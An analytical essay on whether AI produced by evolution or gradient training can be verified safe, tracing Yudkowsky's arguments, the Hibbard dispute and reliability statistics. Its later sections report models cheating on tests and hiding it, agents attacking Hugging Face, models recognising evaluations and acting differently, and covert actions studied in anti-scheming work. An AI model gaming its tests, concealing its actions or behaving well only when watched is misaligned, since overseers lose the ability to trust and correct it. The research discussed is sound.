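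Yudkowsky considered failures of this general kind. For one to occur, a change would have to pass the screening, alter the AI's goals in a way neither the AI nor its fellows could detect, and help it to reproduce. He thought it "unlikely verging on the absurd" that enough such changes would build up to cause a catastrophe, and suggested keeping copies of the original AI to watch for trouble. He seems to have been too confident, since Ofria's organisms got past the test even though they were far too simple to plan a deception.

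However, they don't refute Yudkowsky's idea, because Ofria's screen only measured behaviour, while Yudkowsky imagined an AI that understood its own code and could work out what a mutation would do. Ofria was also trying to remove what selection rewarded. If a safety feature doesn't lower the score, a copy without it gains nothing by getting past the screen, so selection doesn't favour copies that do. Screening is therefore more promising against accidental damage than against changes that improve the score.

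### Testing for the feature

The most direct protection is to include the feature in the fitness function. Programs that lose it then have fewer offspring. Suppose mutation breaks the feature with probability *u* per generation, and a broken program loses a share *s* of its offspring. In a large population, the share of broken programs settles at about

u / s

With *u* = 0.001 and a penalty of 1%, about 10% of the programs will be broken at any time. If programs that fail the test have no offspring at all, 0.1% will be broken. The feature no longer disappears, however long the run goes on, whereas without a test it had a 0.7% chance of surviving. The designers can choose an intact program at the end.

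Selection preserves only what the test measures, as Feldt's landing software showed. Yudkowsky hoped that if the AI began with a detailed understanding of Friendliness and faced a decent range of situations, any simple mutation that damaged its goals would fail at least one test. That seems reasonable for crude damage, but less so for a change that affects only untested situations, just as x³+x²+1 differed from x²+x+1 only at values nobody had tried.

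Yudkowsky headed his conclusion "Evolution is Not Safe", though his verdict was milder. He could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe, but he thought a project that combined all these protections and took the problem seriously from the start "would probably work out okay". He still considered directed evolution substantially less safe than letting an AI modify itself deliberately, the approach the Singularity Institute planned to take.

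### Does the target have to survive exactly?

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky took the stricter position that an AI rewriting its own code has to keep its optimization target through every rewrite.

He didn't expect such an AI to change its target on purpose. He wouldn't take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die, and an AI would have the same kind of reason to keep its goals. But it could change its target by mistake. To prevent this, he suggested formal proof, which engineers use to verify chips with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a program fills in the details, and a simpler program checks every line, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI might prove that each new version of itself had the same target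 before switching to that version.

The chapter rejects evolutionary programming, by which it means the evolution of programs in general. The process is random, and the resulting code does what people asked for most of the time, under the conditions they tested, but may also do something else. Yudkowsky concluded that the technique was intrinsically unsuited to Friendly AI, which requires repeated self-improvement that precisely preserves the target.

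Such precision is necessary because the rewriting is repeated. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of keeping the target, the chance that the target survives 1,000 rewrites is 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each rewrite can fail only about once in 100,000 times. It would be very hard to establish such a low rate by testing, but a valid proof would guarantee a rate of zero for whatever the proof covers.

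*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which repeats much of the chapter's material, appeared with a critical reply by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen points out that engineering has more in common with evolution than Yudkowsky suggests. Engineers also start with inherited designs, modify them, and repeatedly test and refine them, with no guarantee of an optimal result. Allen wasn't discussing the preservation of goals in particular, but his point bears on whether it must be exact. Ruling out a method just because it is imprecise would also rule out a good deal of ordinary engineering.

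Yudkowsky's own example of a bridge also supports a weaker standard. An engineer only has to show that the bridge will carry at least 30 tons, not calculate the exact weight it will carry. Similarly, an AI's target could change a little without harm, as long as it stayed within an acceptable range. But many small changes could add up and take it out of that range, so something would have to correct them along the way. The formula *u*/*s* describes a simple case, in which mutations keep breaking the feature but selection removes the broken programs fast enough to keep most of the population intact.

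*Creating Friendly AI* had also relied on correction. It claimed that an AI could recover from any error, "no matter how horrifying", if its goal system treated its goals as possibly mistaken and looked for faults in the process that produced them. Keeping every detail of the original target would even be a disadvantage for such an AI, because that would also keep the programmers' mistakes.

How exactly evolution must preserve the designers' goals depends on who can correct the AI later. If people can still switch it off and repair it, approximate preservation may be good enough. Yudkowsky assumed that they couldn't, because the AI would be too powerful. Then only the AI could correct itself, and whatever makes it correct its errors would have to survive almost perfectly, while its other goals could be preserved less exactly. This requirement is narrower than the chapter's, but blind evolution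 without a test for that part doesn't meet it either.

Engineers can prove a chip correct because they can state exactly what it should compute. Nobody had a comparable statement of what a Friendly AI should do, and without one it is not clear what a proof would establish.

### Cheating by trained models

The strongest current AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient methods rather than evolution, but there are still many recent cases of them getting high scores in ways their designers did not want.

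In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of cheating of any publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR was trying to measure the length of the tasks the model could complete, based on how long they would take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

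In July the UK's AI Security Institute published results from testing five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five broke the rules in some runs, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* connects these results with an evaluation during which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

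An evolved program and a trained model come to exploit a scoring system in different ways. GenProg's candidates produced the empty list by chance, and selection kept it. During a single test, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol can look for a weakness in a scoring system it has never seen before. Training may well have encouraged this. Developers often use reinforcement learning that rewards a model for results a computer can check, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* explains that this can also reward finding a hidden answer key. These findings are further evidence for Yudkowsky's first premise, that a measure of success can differ from what people want, but they don't show that a model once had better goals and lost them.

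His argument about features that gradually disappear applies less well to gradient training. Random mutation can break a feature that has no effect on the score, but in gradient training a weight that has no effect on the error has a rate of 0, so the rule that adjusts the weights leaves it unchanged. The calculation with 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ therefore doesn't apply directly. However, a network's features usually share weights, so training that changes those weights for another purpose can still damage a feature. In a severe form of this, called catastrophic forgetting, a network that learns a new task loses its ability to perform earlier ones. Many training procedures also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which slowly erases anything that no longer reduces the error.

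Gradient training endangers a feature that makes the score worse at least as much as evolution would, because the gradient points in the direction that weakens the feature, while blind mutation has to hit on a change that removes it. But developers can also train for the feature, and this seems to make a large difference. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributed the differences largely to training techniques, including training meant to make models behave well. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found cheating rates from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the startup Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests differ, so one can't compare the percentages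 directly (Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's), but such wide ranges would be surprising if gradient training unavoidably led to cheating.

A low rate is only partly reassuring, for the reason Ofria discovered. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the Center for AI Safety's test, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring. METR found it somewhat comforting that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because more serious problems would probably have been visible too. It warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

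## Whether testing can replace understanding

Suppose a program is meant to compute x²+x+1 but actually computes x²+x+1+(x³−x). This is the earlier formula x³+x²+1 in another form, so it is right at x = −1, 0 and 1. Someone who can read the program can see that the extra term makes it wrong for every other number, but someone who can only run it has to try one of those numbers to find the error. A test at 2 would expose this program but not x²+x+1+(x³−x)(x−2), which passes all four tests and gives 37 instead of 13 at x = 3. However many values the tester tries, some formula is right for all of them and wrong elsewhere.

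Tests prove more if the tester knows something about the program. Two polynomials with no power of x higher than x³ are identical if they agree at four different values of x. If the tester knows that both the program and the correct formula are of this kind, correct answers at four different values prove the program right. A complete test of a sorting network similarly relies on knowing that the network only compares and swaps values.

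The safety argument is about systems whose workings nobody understands, so people's confidence in them has to come from tests. Tests alone can't show that a powerful system is safe, because they cover only some situations and the system will meet others, including some that it has brought about itself.

### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a story, which he told in his draft chapter of 2006 and again in *Magical Categories* (2008). The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each until it got them all right. It might only have memorized those 100 answers, so they tested it on the other 100 photos, and it got those right too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed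 the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source, and the story is probably not true. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, none of which cites a first-hand report. They differ on the decade, the army, the number of photos and whether a satellite took them. In some the network detects clouds, in others shadows, the time of day or differences in film development. In the version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told in 1992, the tanks were in sunshine and the empty forest was under clouds.

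Branwen traces the story to the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. According to Kanal, their method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested afterwards that it was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen guesses that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and thinks that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually turned it into a finding. Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and an earlier report from their group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

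Similar failures happen, though they are usually milder. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a program trained to recognize cars on one collection of photos scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. In a 2019 study, an image classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark. Branwen thinks the exact failure in the tank story is unlikely with modern methods, because developers train networks on large, varied collections and often brighten or darken the images at random. He recommends using real examples instead of the tank story.

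The 100 photos that the researchers held back could not expose the problem because they came from the same outings as the first 100. *Magical Categories* calculates that there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, since each has 65,536 pixels. The number of ways to sort these images into "tank" and "no tank" is 2 to the power of that number. Each labelled photo eliminates half of the remaining ways, so 200 photos still leave unimaginably many. The one a network learns depends on the preferences built into its learning method, called its inductive bias. A method that favours simple rules may well produce a network that detects brightness instead of tanks.

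### The dispute about smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that fairly simple machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as fixed emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In his chapter, Yudkowsky uses this proposal and the tank story as examples of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence would tile the galaxy with molecular smileys if the trained network also counted a tiny picture of a smiley as a smile.

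The two men had already disagreed about this approach. In an email of May 2003, Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if he supported regulation, he would prohibit Hibbard's "reinforcement architecture" because it was invariably fatal. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. The longer exchange began on 4 June 2006, when Yudkowsky sent the chapter to several mailing lists for comment (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*).

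Hibbard objected the next day that he had never suggested using networks like the army's. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than people do, and that a smiley would not fool it. He had also changed his proposal in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. Another would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness that the first set recognized. In a later summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions because he imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

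Yudkowsky replied that the AI could certainly tell human smiles from molecular smileys, since any program can distinguish two images by comparing their pixels. He was concerned with whether it would classify both as smiles. Suppose its training examples are three smiles, labeled positive, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative. Later it encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smileys. One rule counts only human smiles as positive and another also counts the smileys, but both fit all 15 training examples. More intelligence wouldn't make the AI choose the rule its makers had in mind. If the tank researchers had wanted a weather detector, and a slightly different learning method had produced a tank detector from the same photos, they would have called that network stupid.

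Yudkowsky had given another reason in an earlier message. While the AI is still weak, he wrote, it can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark one as wrong. By the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct.

Hibbard answered that people rely on a broad consensus about categories whenever they talk to each other. An AI rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn this consensus, and hardly anyone disagrees about whether a molecular smiley is human. He admitted that some cases would be ambiguous. *Magical Categories* describes one in which pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody who labelled those pictures would have had to think about that question.

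Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger design. It would treat dead people as maximally unhappy, so the AI had no reason to kill unhappy ones. It would average people's happiness instead of adding it up, so the AI couldn't gain simply by changing the number of people, and it would weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. In *Magical Categories* he argued that the two-layer system would only change what the AI mass-produced, from smileys to whatever its learned concept counted as people agreeing with it. Even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't be enough, because the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

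Hibbard had a good point that a very intelligent AI would know a smiley is not a happy person. Today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, can easily explain the difference. But an AI can know what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else. While they are weak, an AI that values happy people and one that values anything shaped like a smile would both try to please their trainers, so testing their behaviour then might not distinguish them. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world, but his examples show only that training could produce the wrong one.

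### How much a clean record proves

Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would always remain friendly and thought that "more likely" was about the best people could hope for. Statistics can tell us how much more likely a series of successful tests makes it. Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* tests without a failure is

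(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is so large that this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who reported that their operations had caused no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3%.

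The 100 extra photos in the tank story would give the same bound, an error rate of at most about 3%. That bound would have been sound for photos taken in the same way, but the network's error rate on the Pentagon's photos was about 50%. The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. If they aren't, running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

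Even with a representative sample, it takes many tests to show that a failure rate is low. If an AI handles a million requests a day and has passed 3,000 representative tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 failures a day. It would have to pass three million tests to lower that limit to one failure a day.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. At NASA's Langley Research Center, they considered a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the engineers wait for a single failure, which still gives only a very rough estimate, they can expect to wait this long:

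| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli noted that projects can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

They also examined whether engineers could save time by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the requirement would allow about 2.8 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. Even if the improvement continued at the same rate, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults and could expect to wait 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

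Another possibility is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion. But testing can't establish independence at such low rates, because it would take too many runs to measure how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli thought that experiments with multiple versions gave reason to doubt that failures are independent. Neural networks could also share a failure, since three networks trained on the tank photos could easily all learn to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

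There are exceptions. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test it ten times a second, it would need only 16 days of testing. But this doesn't help with an aircraft's flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

All of this applies to hand-written software as much as to neural networks. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability one can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest". Flight software developers test extensively, but they also review the code and trace each part of it to a requirement. They can't trace the individual weights of a trained network to requirements.

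### How safety engineers treated neural networks

This did not lead safety engineers around 2000 to reject neural networks altogether. In *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), written for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Paulo Lisboa reviewed networks that were already in use. He recommended a disciplined development process to make them dependable, with carefully chosen data and validation on independent cases.

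Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York wanted something closer to a safety case for the network itself. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), they observed that engineers had no analytical method for certifying a network, so networks in safety-critical work were typically limited to giving advice. They proposed four criteria: developers should have safely mapped the function from inputs to outputs, the network's observable behaviour should be predictable and repeatable, it should tolerate faulty inputs, and it should not produce hazardous outputs. A good test score can't establish the last criterion, which also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

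Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed that people don't always have to rely on tests to check an evolved system. The agents in her *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) follow plans that consist of a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. Before an agent starts work, a program formally verifies that the agent's plan satisfies certain constraints. Evolutionary operators then change the plan while the agent is in use. The program verifies the plan again after each change and repairs it if it violates a constraint.

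Suppose a rover must never drive with its drill in the ground. The verifier can follow every possible path through the plan, including those nobody has thought of testing, and check that the rover never does this on any of them.

Repeated verification can be slow, so Gordon also identified changes that are guaranteed to preserve certain constraints. For example, a change that only removes a transition between two states can't create a path to a forbidden state, so the rover can skip the check. Adding a transition could create such a path, so the plan needs checking again. She also developed faster methods that recheck only what a change might have affected.

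This is a counterexample to the claim that evolved systems can only be tested. But it works because people chose the states and know what they mean. A plan with a "drill down" state can satisfy the constraint even while a broken sensor reports that the drill is up. An ordinary neural network may have no state that corresponds to the drill.

Because individual weights have no traceable purpose, current aviation guidance requires other evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model generalizes and remains stable within them. They must also monitor the system in use and explain its outputs to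 the people who need explanations. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it avoids the problem of systems that change after testing.

Kurd and Kelly set criteria for the finished network, whereas the European guidance requires evidence about the data, the training process, the model and its use. The guidance also requires developers to limit situations unlike those tested, which weakens the premise that a system will encounter them. For example, a network that helps pilots find the runway can hand the task back to them in conditions it isn't approved for. Such limits are much harder to write down for an AI meant to do almost any work a person can do at a computer.

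### Goals that fit the training but not the test

The AI in Hibbard's proposal would remain skilled in a new situation, but its goal would turn out to be the wrong one. Researchers have since produced this failure, called goal misgeneralization, under controlled conditions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. A test with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed this, however many levels it included.

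Unlike the tank researchers, they could choose exactly how the test differed from training. They also found that putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This supports the usual advice to vary the training data, but somebody has to work out what to vary, which is obvious with a coin, at least in hindsight.

In a second study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, the agent learned to follow another player who knew the order. When the researchers replaced this player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe that it was losing points. Throughout training, following the other player had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.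 The reward had always been correct, unlike the badly designed measures of success that had misled many evolutionary searches.

These agents were small and had a single narrow task, and the researchers had looked for situations in which two plausible goals would lead to different behavior. The experiments therefore show that the failure occurs, but not how common it is in large models.

### Models that recognize a test

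A tester normally assumes that a system doesn't treat a test differently from real use. In 2008 a commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that this might not hold for the smile-seeking AI. The few smiles it could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could produce later, so its main reason to behave well early on would be to deceive them.

Existing language models can often tell tests from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to rate how likely each one was to be a test. If one test and one real conversation are picked at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives the test the higher rating 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%,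 and people achieved 92%.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. On a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

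But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they thought they weren't. So the researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement. Still, covert actions fell a long way, and they remained less common than before the training even when the models didn't believe they were in a test, which suggests that awareness doesn't explain all of the improvement.

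A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the test nearly worthless. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model very often remarked on being tested during preliminary testing by Apollo. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

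Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognizes 90% of them and would behave well in those regardless. Only the other 300 provide information about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the 3/*n* bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. The testers don't know the figure is 90%, though, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Developers can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations. They can also monitor models after release, or look inside a model for signs that it has recognized a test. Realistic tests work best for situations that already occur in ordinary use. They are much harder to build for rare and dangerous situations, such as an opportunity for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control, because the developer has to make the opportunity look real without providing it.

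## Whether there was a transparent alternative

Advice to avoid genetic programming and neural networks is useful only if people can build an equally capable AI in some other way. They clearly can for certain narrow tasks, but nobody in 2000 had built a general intelligence by any method, so both sides were arguing about what their preferred methods might eventually produce.

### Models an auditor can question

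Decision trees and Bayesian networks were the usual candidates where somebody had to account for each decision. A Bayesian network has a node for each variable, arrows that show which variables directly influence which others, and a table of probabilities at each node. For the bank's 30 yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant, a full table of how often every combination occurs would need more than a billion numbers. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240. Each number has a plain meaning, such as how often people with a low income and a previous default will default again. An auditor can compare it with the bank's records and follow the arrows from an applicant's address to the decision.

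Bayesian networks can be transparent because people choose variables that mean something to them. MIRI points out that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept isn't necessarily any clearer than a large neural network. MIRI also wonders how the comparison with logic changes with size. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 of each, the Bayesian network might be easier, because one can at least query it for the probability of a given statement.

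MIRI quotes a 2009 work by Nusser, who held that methods people can interpret usually have limited predictive power. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in 2019 for data whose columns already have a meaning, such as criminal records. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. But nobody has found a short list of rules for recognizing a face or continuing a paragraph. A single pixel means almost nothing, so the system has to learn useful variables, and people don't choose what those variables mean.

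### Designing a mind from a theory

The Singularity Institute wanted to design a general intelligence deliberately. In October 2000 its director, Brian Atkins, wrote that it had "no plans at this point to make use of evolutionary programming techniques". Yudkowsky intended to start from a theory in which intelligence consists of many specialized parts that depend on one another. Programmers would build those parts for known purposes, and the resulting seed AI would gradually take over improving them.

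In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI protect its goals by using a description of its own design, including what each feature is for. Before changing its design, the AI would use the description to predict whether the change would damage a feature it ought to keep. If the description recorded that winning at chess matters only because the programmers enjoy it, the AI could reject an edit that cut this connection. So the plan depended on the AI's understanding of itself at least as much as on people's understanding of the AI.

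He also thought that design would work better than evolution. He admitted that evolved algorithms feel different from human code, less modular and "more organic", and that human designers may be stuck with modular designs. But he considered the comparison unfair, because nobody had compared a billion rounds of human improvement with a billion random mutations. He argued that a fast enough AI could think through every change, and that blind mutation would then make sense only for pieces about the size of a sorting routine.

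That argument assumes a fast, thoughtful AI already exists. It doesn't explain how people could design the first one, which is where his critics disagreed with him most.

### The case for growing one

In September 2000 J. R. Molloy suggested on a mailing list that superintelligence might well emerge from genetic programming, and that people could terminate any agents that showed unfriendly tendencies. Eugene Leitl (2000) accepted the first idea but answered the second with "[insert derisive laughter here]". He wrote that a superintelligence "won't come from explicit programming by humans". He saw no path to robust AI except to copy biology, by reproducing brain development in a computer, or to breed something that made the best use of the available hardware. He cited the slow progress of the software industry and pointed to human beings as proof that evolution works.

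The mirror shows that evolution can produce intelligence, not that design can't. Still, it was one more success than the designers had.

In a later message, Leitl guessed that Yudkowsky was avoiding evolutionary algorithms because their products were "extremely unlikely to be friendly", and agreed that they were. He added that avoiding them might not help. If an AI keeps rewriting parts of itself, some parts may spread because they are good at spreading, whatever the AI's goals, and so "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door". Since he considered the workable methods dangerous, he came to favour a temporary halt to such research, a position he said he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". Atkins replied that no such halt would happen.

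Atkins also told Leitl that he had bigger worries than the institute, among them Hugo de Garis, who was "just waiting for faster processing". De Garis was evolving neural-network modules for an artificial brain on special-purpose hardware. He argued that the method's great advantage was that it could build things too complex for any engineer to understand, because the search needs only a score for each candidate. Whitby and Yudkowsky thought this was the danger of the method.

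Ben Goertzel, whose company was building an AI system called Webmind, was more relaxed about the result. Atkins forwarded an email in which Goertzel said he had no big concerns about AI becoming evil from motives of its own, though he worried about evil people using it. He said AI systems on the Internet wouldn't develop among predators and prey, and their "fitness" would consist of "being as useful as possible to their human masters".

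This argument starts from Yudkowsky's own premise, that selection preserves what the fitness function rewards, but reaches a hopeful conclusion. In the same email, Goertzel included an extract from his forthcoming book that gives reasons to doubt that conclusion. He imagined a community of Webminds, each programmed to become happier when the others are happy. A single selfish Webmind would have an advantage. Other people would notice and introduce more of them, and the compassionate society would dissolve. He thought a global authority could never keep them out. The compassionate Webminds might refuse to deal with selfish ones, but then the selfish ones would learn to hide the signs of their selfishness. He still doubted that this would end in warfare, because Webminds could adapt much faster than people do.

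Goertzel didn't rely on evolution alone. His outline of the Webmind system has a chapter on evolutionary programming among several on logical inference. In a later essay, he proposed giving an AI its values through both explicit programming and teaching by experience, and arranging those values in a structure he thought more likely to survive self-modification.

### Learning against proof

In his 2003 critique, Hibbard objected that the institute's plan treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, when learning is more fundamental. He argued that reasoning develops because a learner has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a reward. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning, and that non-Bayesian reasoning appeared to be mathematically impossible. They were partly addressing different questions,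 because Hibbard was asking about the mechanism of intelligence. Bayes' rule determines what an ideal reasoner should conclude from its evidence, but it doesn't provide a mechanism that can reach those conclusions in a reasonable time.

In June 2006 Hibbard applied this to safety. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that his design would never violate certain invariants, which are properties that stay true through every change. Hibbard found this hard to reconcile with effective learning, which tends to use "outside-the-box mechanisms like genetic mutations and inspired, crazy ideas".

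A system can, however, consider any number of crazy ideas and adopt only those it can prove harmless. Gordon's agents similarly mutated their plans and then verified them. But if the system can prove only one good idea in a thousand harmless, it discards 999 improvements for each one it keeps, while a rival without this rule keeps them all. Hibbard's point is therefore stronger as a prediction about which kind of AI will advance faster than as a claim that learning and proof are incompatible.

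Yudkowsky had already called his own alternative, *Creating Friendly AI*, "confessedly incomplete" in 2003. When Hibbard remarked in the same exchange that he surely hadn't repudiated everything in it, Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't think offhand of "any particular positive proposal" he would still call correct, although some of its criticisms of other methods still held. So the institute could say in some detail what a safe design would have to do, but it didn't have such a design.

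### The warning of 2006

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, warns about what would happen if the wrong methods matured first. He wrote that researchers couldn't invent Friendly AI at the last moment and bolt it onto a finished design. Neural networks and evolutionary programming had grown powerful over decades, but the people developing them weren't thinking about long-term safety. In his nightmare scenario, researchers would have "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques" that could produce a dangerous AI, but they couldn't build a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of work from scratch. He compared this to the Y2K problem, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers hadn't foreseen what later ones would need.

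In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky had already written that people who didn't understand what they were doing might "brute-force AI" with "truly insane amounts of computing power", but that they could not brute-force Friendliness.

In 2012 a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained on two graphics cards won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next decade, networks with many layers took over speech recognition, translation and text generation, and much of the improvement came from more data and computing power. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the outcome in terms Yudkowsky might have used: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The result is a web of connections that "no human can easily decipher".

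Yudkowsky was therefore right that the techniques would mature before anyone could understand the systems they produced, that most of them would be public, and that computing power would make up for missing understanding. He was less right about which techniques would matter. Developers train the leading models with gradient methods, not with evolution, the other method he named. In the 2006 draft of the chapter, he had likened to alchemy the early belief that networks trained by backpropagation would be intelligent. The comparison is defensible, since those early researchers had little basis for their belief and his remark about brute force left room for what happened later. But nobody would have guessed from it that backpropagation would succeed before other methods.

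Yudkowsky's claim that these techniques can't be used to build a safe AI is still disputed. It rests on his requirement that an AI preserve its target exactly while rewriting itself to the point where no one can correct it. People who expect to make trained networks safe can point to results such as the large fall in covert actions after OpenAI's anti-scheming training. Yudkowsky can answer that good behaviour in a system its developers can still retrain is little evidence of how an AI will behave once they can no longer correct it.

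It is also unclear whether the field passed over a better route. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, began the Cyc project in 1984. Over several decades its staff entered millions of common-sense statements by hand without achieving general intelligence. That is evidence against hand-written knowledge, but Yudkowsky had rejected that approach too, and nobody tried his own plan on a large scale. Deep learning's success shows that it was the easier route but does not rule out others.

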